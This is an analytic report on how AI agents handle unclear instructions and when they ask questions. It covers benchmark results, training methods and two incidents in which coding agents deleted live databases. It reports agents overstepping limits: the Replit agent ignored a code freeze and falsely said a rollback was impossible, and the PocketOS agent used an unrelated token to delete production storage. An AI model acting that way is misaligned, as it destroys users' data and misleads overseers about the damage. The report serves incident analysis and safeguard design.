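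A better error message can supply the missing information. "Payment not found" only shows the refund agent that the call failed. Adding "this customer has one gift card on file" gives it something else to try. The instruction in NVIDIA's assistant, "Respond with a real output", doesn't explain why the model's reply was empty. However, developers have to anticipate a problem to write a useful message for it, and such messages cannot help an agent that is searching for a document that does not exist.

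When the agent has no good option left, a person should take over. The software should trigger this handover, because models differ so much in how readily they stop. Model F often stopped by itself, whereas Model E usually continued until it ran out of tokens. The person needs to know what the agent tried and whether any of it took effect, or they may repeat the same steps.

For the refund agent, a company could combine these measures. After the first failure, the tool returns the payment methods on file. If the agent sends the same call again, the software blocks it and repeats that list. On a third attempt, the software sends the case to a member of staff, with the order number and the error. A limit of 30 steps would stop other loops, including the paraphrased searches that the detector misses.

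## Agents given incomplete or ambiguous instructions

Companies rarely write down everything an agent needs to know. Two experiments took tasks that agents can usually do and reran them with less clear instructions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., February 2026) deleted facts from long office and programming tasks and let agents ask a simulated user for them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., October 2026) compared 20 combinations of model and scaffolding and did not answer the agents' questions. Success fell sharply in both experiments, and agents often guessed where a question would have helped.

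### Four ways an instruction can be unclear

| What is unclear | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A request that names an input file but gives no task | The agent produces something nobody wanted |
| A detail | "Change the background color of top-header cells", with no colour given | The result is of the right kind but has a wrong value |
| A word with two meanings | "Set up biweekly bread deliveries" (twice a week or every two weeks) | The agent places a valid order that the user did not mean |
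| A limit on what the agent may do | A request to schedule a customer meeting that does not say which records are off limits | The agent finishes the job in a forbidden way |

The bread order is an invented example. The colour example comes from Pu and colleagues, and the other two come from Huang and colleagues. Pu and colleagues mostly use "constraint" to mean a detail such as a threshold or date range, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean a limit on the agent's actions, so the two papers' results for constraints can't be compared.

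Vague phrases may be harder for an agent to notice than missing details because they can look complete. When Pu and colleagues deleted information from tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of them, but it solved only 19.2% when they replaced the information with phrases such as "the file". They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Their published tasks use only deletion, and they leave requests with several valid readings for other researchers to study.

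Huang and colleagues instead found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information. This is probably because their ambiguous versions kept some clues to the right reading, while an agent has almost no clues when information is missing, as in "the file".

### Deleting facts and letting agents ask

Pu and colleagues built 285 unclear tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas tests work across many connected tools. Gemini 3 Flash marked each piece of information in each original task, rated how much it mattered and how easily an agent could guess it, and wrote new versions with one or two pieces removed.

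The researchers then ran agents on each version. They labelled the deleted information critical if every attempt failed and harmless if every attempt succeeded. They also removed versions that the deletion had turned into a different but complete task, as when "find users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

GPT-4.1 played the user. It had the original instructions and answered questions about the deleted information, but left everything else to the agent's judgement. The agent's prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and named the tool for asking the user questions, so these agents had more encouragement to ask than most agents used by businesses.

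In one task, the agent receives an attendance file and a PDF of salary rates, and must calculate each employee's total earnings for April and save a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The unclear version omits the instruction to calculate earnings but keeps the files and the column names. The agent is expected to ask what to calculate, although it could probably work that out from the second column name.

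A bookkeeper would be more likely to ask whether overtime is paid at a higher rate. The original instructions don't mention overtime, so the simulated user could not have answered. The experiment measures whether agents recover the information the researchers deleted, but real instructions have other gaps too.

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is generous, since a payroll agent normally gets one attempt.

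| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Facts deleted | Deleted, but agent could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
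| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on MCP-Atlas.)

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how often unclear instructions cause failures at work, because Pu and colleagues chose MCP-Atlas tasks that three of the models could solve with full instructions, and half of the unclear versions were ones on which every trial had failed. The recovery is more informative. Asking for clarification recovered more than half of the lost success on MCP-Atlas for most of the models.

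On software repairs, three of the four models rarely asked questions. Of the 31 tasks missing critical information, GPT-5.2 solved none when it could not ask and 71% when it could. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them without asking, perhaps because it found more clues in the code. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its partial-progress score was seven points higher when the tool for asking questions was available, so small differences in these results may be noise.

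Asking questions helped much less on TheAgentCompany, where average success rose from 30% to 37%. Agents failed about a third of those tasks even with full instructions, so incomplete instructions don't explain many of their failures.

### Comparing models and scaffolding

Huang and colleagues started with 48 computer tasks, such as compiling sales reports and setting directory permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted six unclear versions of each task, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. The researchers reviewed these drafts. Five models then ran the original tasks and the unclear versions three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

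In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The ambiguous request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with no goal gives the file's location and some prohibitions. In all three versions, the agent succeeds only by submitting the line count. An agent that wrote a sensible paragraph about the file would fail, as would one that asked what to do and waited.

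A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the original task and obeyed its original limits, including any that the unclear version left out. To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness given full instructions. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes the answer supplies everything missing and the agent did no harm before asking.

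| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed limits | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
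| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents asked questions most often when they had no goal, which is the easiest gap to notice. Even then, their questions addressed only 37% of the failures that full instructions would probably have prevented. Unclear context increased average token use the most, by more than half, probably because agents searched through possible sources.

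The 0% success rate with missing limits doesn't mean that agents ignore rules. In a task about scheduling a customer meeting, the full request forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that certain files expose credentials. The version without limits removes both warnings and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened those files was following its instructions. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still forbids secret material but describes the same files as part of the submission process.

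The models that did best with full instructions did worst with unclear ones:

| Model | Success with full instructions | Average success with unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |

This scoring penalises any agent that stops to ask. Estimating success as if the agents' questions had been answered did not change the order of the models, but it did change the order of the harnesses. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of unclear runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind Codex in actual success but 6.4 points ahead in the estimates.

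The best harness also depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company therefore needs to test the combination of model and harness it plans to use, with requests as vague as those its staff write. It also needs to run each test more than once, because DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three runs on 39.9% of the unclear tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%.

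### How shared context fills the gaps

People rely on common ground to follow incomplete or ambiguous instructions. A bookkeeper told to "do the April payroll" can open March's spreadsheet, remember that weekend shifts pay extra, and ask a colleague about anything odd. At a bakery that has delivered twice a week for years, nobody needs to explain "biweekly". Employees learn unstated limits from training and from how colleagues react, so most would not open customers' account records to schedule a meeting.

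An agent usually starts with a prompt and a list of tools. Its context window doesn't include last month's work or what a manager said in conversation. The agent does share much general knowledge with the user, and the MCP-Atlas results suggest that this helps. When the deleted information was background, such as jargon or a common convention, the models still solved 75% to 92% of tasks without asking. When it was a data source or a detail such as a threshold, they solved 31% to 49%. The first range is rough because only 12 tasks lacked background.

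An agent can find some local knowledge itself. It can list a folder to find the attendance file, or open March's payroll to see how the company treats overtime. This is usually less disruptive than asking a person, so the agent should try it first.

### When to ask

Suppose that an instruction still has two possible readings. The likelier one is right with probability q, acting on the wrong one costs L, and a question costs c, including the user's time and any delay. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)L. If it asks and gets a clear answer, the cost is c. It should therefore ask when:

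(1 − q)L > c

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of having read an instruction correctly (q = 0.9), and asking for clarification costs $5 (c = $5). If a mistake costs $500, acting without asking has an expected cost of $50, so the agent should ask. If a mistake costs $20, the expected cost is $2, so it should go ahead. Asking and acting have the same expected cost when a mistake costs c/(1 − q), or $50.

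By the same rule, an agent needs a confidence of 1 − c/L before it acts, which is 99% for the $500 mistake and 75% for the $20 mistake. If an instruction has more than two readings, q is still the probability of the most likely one.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a good estimate of q, and agents tend to be overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions with its results on five benchmarks. Its confidence exceeded its success rate on all five, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and the prompt. If an agent puts q at 99.5% when it is really 90%, it calculates an expected cost of $2.50 for the $500 mistake and acts, although the true expected cost is $50.

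Agents may also give too little weight to the damage a mistake could do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, L. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded the same operations so that they affected a shared or live system instead of a contained one. The agents were barely less likely to act, even though a mistake would then do far more damage.

Agents ask fewer questions when the prompt says the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The executive's 124 answers raised the model's score for partial progress by 16.7 points. The waiting user's 142 extra answers added only another 8.9 points, so each extra answer raised the score about half as much on average.

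A question may also fail to settle anything. If it does so only with probability r, the agent still faces the original risk the rest of the time, and the rule becomes:

r(1 − q)L > c

With the $500 mistake, it is still worth spending $5 on a question that works one time in five, but not on one that works one time in twenty.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example of a useless question. A user requests a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. One model responds, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives the wrong figure, 131,028. Another model requests the period, the user specifies 2019, and the model gives the correct figure, 73,260.

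Finally, c rises as users tire of questions, and their answers may become less careful. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may deserve approval, but a person who nearly always clicks "yes" is likely to miss one that does not.

For a busy user, one message with three questions may be better than three messages, because combining questions can reduce interruptions. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in the agents' questions, and the most common one was asking several things at once. The reviewing model found flaws in GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any, yet GPT-5.2 gained as much from asking as any other model on MCP-Atlas.

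### Teaching models to ask

CIGAsk, a method from Li and colleagues, trains a model with separate rewards for when it asks a clarifying question and what it asks. For timing, the model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, loses 0.3 points for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for answering a clear request directly.

The reward for content depends on how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to:

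log P(correct answer, with reply) − log P(correct answer, without reply)

If the reply "2019" raises this probability from 20% to 60%, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the request leaves the probability about the same, so it scores close to zero.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial documents. With ordinary prompting, the model asked for clarification on 41% of clear questions but only 33% of ambiguous ones. After training, it asked on 26% of clear questions and 87% of ambiguous ones, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.481 to 0.795 out of 1. The training rewarded both the timing and the content of the model's questions. Without the timing reward, the trained model asked on only 17% of ambiguous questions. Without the content reward, it still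 asked often, but its answers after asking were worse.

The trained model would still interrupt people too often. Only 16% of questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. The test also involved answering questions rather than taking actions, so it does not show how well the method works for agents.

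In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for agents on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. They trained a separate small model to monitor the agent's tool calls and ask the user a question when something seemed to be missing. The reward was how much the user's reply raised the probability that this model assigned to the user's true goal. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so generic questions could not earn the reward.

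Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success was 23.0%, slightly below the starting rate. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose 5.4 points. There were only 50 airline tasks, so each agent solved fewer than three more of them on average.

Deng and colleagues also gave one of the agents the user's full goal from the start. Its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%, compared with 17.8% with the trained questioner, so most of its failures had little to do with unclear instructions. In a test that varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra exchanges cluttered the context window.

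The design has a weakness for business use because the questioner intervenes after a tool call. That works when the call is a failed search, but it is too late if the call has already sent a payment.

The two teams disagree about how to score a reply. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model because a model that grades its own questions can shift the standard as it learns. When they let the model under training do the scoring, it asked about 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did the scoring. Deng and colleagues used the model under training, and its reward rose steadily. The tasks and training methods differ too much to show which approach is better for agents.

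Matsnev's method uses a prompt and needs no training. A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from an unclear request, so the agent gives two scores at each step, one for how likely the action is to help and one for how incomplete the request is. If the second score reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent must ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked information. Matsnev scored the models by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were justified with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked a question. The two-score prompt did better than single-score prompts for nearly every model, with an average F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

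However, an agent that asked on every task would score about 0.67, because half its questions would be justified and it would miss no unclear requests. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat that, scoring 0.76. GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 and asked on only about a tenth of the unclear requests. Average task success was also 0.8 points lower than with the best-matched single-score prompt. Matsnev blames the extra work of assessing the request, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

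### Acting on a stated assumption

When an instruction is ambiguous, an agent can act on the more likely reading and tell the user what it assumed. An agent preparing a payroll spreadsheet could write above it, "I calculated overtime at the normal rate. Tell me if it should be higher." The work doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the user may find it easier to correct a draft than to foresee every detail.

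Whether this is cheaper depends on how likely the user is to catch a mistake in time. Suppose that the agent's reading is 90% likely to be right, and a wrong spreadsheet costs $100 if the company uses it but $20 to redo if someone notices first. Reading the note costs $1, and the user catches nine mistakes in ten. The expected cost is:

0.1 × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $100) + $1 = $3.80

Guessing silently would cost $10 on average and asking a question would cost $5, so stating the assumption is the best choice. If using the wrong spreadsheet cost $500 instead, stating the assumption would cost $7.80 on average, and asking would be better.

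Neither experiment tested this option properly. The prompt about the busy executive told Sonnet 4.5 to make reasonable assumptions about minor details but didn't tell it to report them. Huang and colleagues' scoring would fail an agent that submitted a word count instead of a line count, even if it clearly explained its choice and the user could have corrected it in seconds.

The assumption has to appear where the user will read it, so a note at the top of the spreadsheet is more useful than one in the trace. In Roig's tests, when DeepSeek V3.1 substituted one company for another, it often mentioned this only in its reasoning.

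An agent can also do the safe part of a task and ask the user about the rest. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, an agent had to set up permissions for a shared directory but had no stated goal. It listed its tools, read the policy, and asked the user which permissions to set before changing anything. Asking first is better when the next step can't be undone, such as deleting records, because a note about the agent's assumption would come too late for the user to correct it.

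Having an agent state its assumptions does little to enforce limits it was never told about. An agent that hasn't been told customer records are off limits won't list using them as an assumption, so the company has to block access to them in the software.

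## Coding agents that deleted company databases

Coding agents run commands on a company's own systems, so a wrong guess can destroy data. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor deleted the live database holding PocketOS's customer data in nine seconds. The data was eventually recovered in both cases.

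### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The app was a demo, but the data was real, heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports.

The agent had clear instructions in a file of standing rules to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze. SaaStr counts eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but some of them may have been about fake data. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin mentions eleven warnings after describing how the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

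The agent had run into a database that seemed to be empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's first message, which suggested that something had cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. The agent later wrote that it had seen the empty database, panicked and run the command "npm run db:push" without permission.

Commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the description in the app's code. They are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). The agent apparently treated the database as one it could safely rebuild. But at the time, Replit used a single database for previews, tests and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised either. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers could already use separate databases,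 but had to set them up by hand (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025).

The agent could have checked which database it was connected to and counted the rows in each table. The freeze allowed both checks because they don't change anything. An empty result can also come from a faulty query. If the database was empty before the push, an earlier command must have removed the data, and the agent's account doesn't identify that command. The database log would be a better guide to the order of events.

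The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget. Like Cursor's support agent, Replit's agent gave a definite answer without a document to support it. Replit gave the agent access to its documentation on 1 August (Replit, 2025).

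### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.

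To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives its holder access to the host's systems. It searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let the holder delete volumes. The agent sent a single request containing the volume's ID, and Railway's software deleted the production volume without requiring confirmation.

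Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It could have looked up which environment and service used the volume, read Railway's documentation, or asked Crane first.

According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

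Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane's statement that the backups were gone was reasonable but wrong.

### Limits, beliefs and false reports

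Replit's agent broke an explicit limit, and it is hard to see what more Lemkin could have written. PocketOS's limit was less clear. The rule that its agent later quoted bans destructive git commands, which change the history of a project's code, unless the user requests them. A sensible reader would apply the same caution to a storage volume, but the rule doesn't mention one, so a more precise rule might have helped.

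The agents also ran commands without checking their assumptions about what those commands would affect. Better instructions might not prevent this, because an agent that mistakes live data for a test copy can delete it while trying to follow a rule against deleting live data.

The false statement about recovery in the Replit incident was a separate error. If Lemkin had accepted it and rebuilt the database from scratch, he would have lost data that he could have restored. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, admitted the deletion when Crane asked about it, but Railway's dashboard and documentation misled him about the backups.

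The Replit agent's first message suggested that something had cleared the data. This may have been a reasonable inference rather than a cover-up, if the record of the agent's own command had dropped out of its context window. The trace would show whether the record was still there.

### Why the agents' confessions are weak evidence

Crane presented the agent's message as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing", but a model generates an explanation of its actions the same way it generates any other text. If the trace is still in the context window, the model can correctly list the commands it ran. The trace does not contain the internal computation that made one command more likely than another, so the model has no record of why it ran them.

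The way a user asks about a mistake can also shape the agent's explanation. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* notes that the Replit agent admitted its error "when pushed". An agent is likely to apologise when an upset user asks what went wrong, and people who apologise for such mistakes often say they panicked. The agent's use of that word is not evidence that anything like panic occurred in the model.

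Both confessions contain details that don't fit the facts. The Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building for nine days. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given and cited the rule about git commands, though it had not used any git commands.

The reasoning that the agent wrote before running the command is better evidence. If the PocketOS agent referred to "the staging volume" there, that would support its claim that it mistook the target. A company could also run the test suggested for Mona's egg order, by telling the agent that the volume holds production data and checking whether it still deletes the volume.

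### How often agents overstep

Two incidents cannot show how common such mistakes are. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues measured these mistakes in 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

Each instruction had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels), and whether the operation affected a contained system or a shared one (two levels). The clearest versions named a unique object, while the vaguest used phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several objects. The environment and the correct action stayed the same throughout.

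The agents worked in isolated containers, with real or simulated tools and no confirmation steps. Software compared each system's state before and after the run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using an overly broad command on the right object.

| Harness and model | Right action and nothing more | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted | Asked a question |
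|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek V4 overstepped most often overall because it acted in 83% of runs. When it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than the other models.

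How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique object, 67.9% of the actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which accepts only one object, so a guess among several will usually be wrong. But the agents didn't have to guess, and they still acted in about 60% of the runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 71% when the target was clear.

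Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents were barely more cautious about shared systems, and their actions on those systems were no more accurate.

The type of system also affected the results. Agents did more than necessary in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8% on deployment and traffic, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on other kinds of work. Deleting a cloud volume belongs to the riskier group, where a change to a shared routing rule or storage setting can affect services that the user never mentioned.

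Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a built-in tool for asking the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped equally often in both. In Codex it produced fewer dry runs (reports of what it would do) and fewer correct actions, so the extra questions do not seem to have replaced its mistakes.

The rates don't predict how often a company will lose data, because the test removed human approval, most of the prompts were deliberately unclear, and most of the models were small. The study also covers only part of what went wrong in the two incidents. Its prompts always requested some operation, whereas the PocketOS agent chose deletion as a way to do something else. None of the prompts tested whether an agent would obey a freeze.

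### Model error or unsafe design

Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model. He argues that PocketOS used the best model available with explicit safety rules, and that Railway should never have let one unconfirmed request delete a production volume. Madden goes further, calling such cases tool failures rather than agent failures. Abdelwahab stresses that the agent misinterpreted its task, but accepts that Railway's API allowed immediate deletion and that Railway's setup process made it easy to create an overly powerful token.

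Crane, Abdelwahab and Madden all have a stake in the answer. Crane's company stored the token, and he had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab speaks for the host, and Madden's company, Prisma, was promoting a new version of its database software.

There is a good case for calling the deletions model errors. The PocketOS token did no harm until the agent went looking for it. A careful engineer who found a powerful credential in an unrelated file would ask what it was for before using it. Replit's agent disobeyed a plain instruction. These faults are worth correcting even on a well-designed platform, because some actions cannot be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

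But a tired employee or a faulty script could have sent the same request to Railway, with the same result. Better models will also not eliminate the risk. If agents make one destructive mistake per 100,000 commands on average, a company whose agents run 1,000 commands a day has about a 97% chance of at least one such mistake within a year.

Newer models still make this kind of error. In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Madden describes what appears to be the same case and suggests how it could have happened. Older versions of Prisma's software use a disposable second database, which they wipe at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If someone enters the live database's address for this second database, an agent can erase the live one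 just by planning a change, without issuing a command to delete anything.

Each deletion began with a mistake by the model and succeeded because the system's design allowed it. A company can do more about the design, because it can check that a credential lacks permission to delete a database but has no way to verify that a model will never try to delete one.

### Safeguards that would have worked anyway

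Suppose that both agents had made exactly the same mistakes on better-protected systems:

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change live data | The command affects a test database | The deletion request fails |
| A person must approve destructive commands | Works if the request for approval identifies the database as live | The person can stop the deletion |
| The host delays deletions by 48 hours | Probably no help, because the command changed the contents of a database and did not remove the database itself | PocketOS cancels the deletion |
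| Backups are stored separately | The company restores the data | The company restores the data |

Replit has adopted the first of these. According to its current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent's work can still affect live data, because publishing an app applies the agent's structural changes to production. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The restriction doesn't protect an outside database that the user has connected to the project.

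Limiting permissions is harder in the PocketOS case. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab replied that they can be restricted to one project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But this token was for managing domains, and it would have needed access to production if those domains belonged to the live service. Only one kind of access that Abdelwahab lists, the one for third-party apps, can be limited to particular operations. A production token that can change domains may therefore still be able to delete volumes. It is safer to keep production tokens off any machine where an agent can read the files.

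A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't complete it itself. Madden points out that when database tools block a dangerous command, their error messages often name the option that overrides the block, such as "--force". An agent trying to finish its task can add that option. Crane proposes approval through a separate channel, such as a text message.

People also tend to approve requests by habit, so a company should require approval only for a few destructive operations and state what each one would remove. Lemkin didn't know that testing and live use shared a database, so "This may delete 1,206 records from the live app" would have been much clearer to him than "Run db:push?"

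Railway now applies the 48-hour deletion delay to requests made through its API as well as its dashboard. The delay covers only whole volumes, so a company still needs regular snapshots in case an agent deletes rows or tables inside a database. Even a nightly snapshot can be missing up to a day of new records.

Both companies recovered their data from separate copies, but neither knew at first that it could. A company can avoid this uncertainty by restoring a backup as a drill before it gives an agent access, timing the process, and writing down the steps for its staff. The staff then don't have to ask the agent in an emergency whether recovery is possible.
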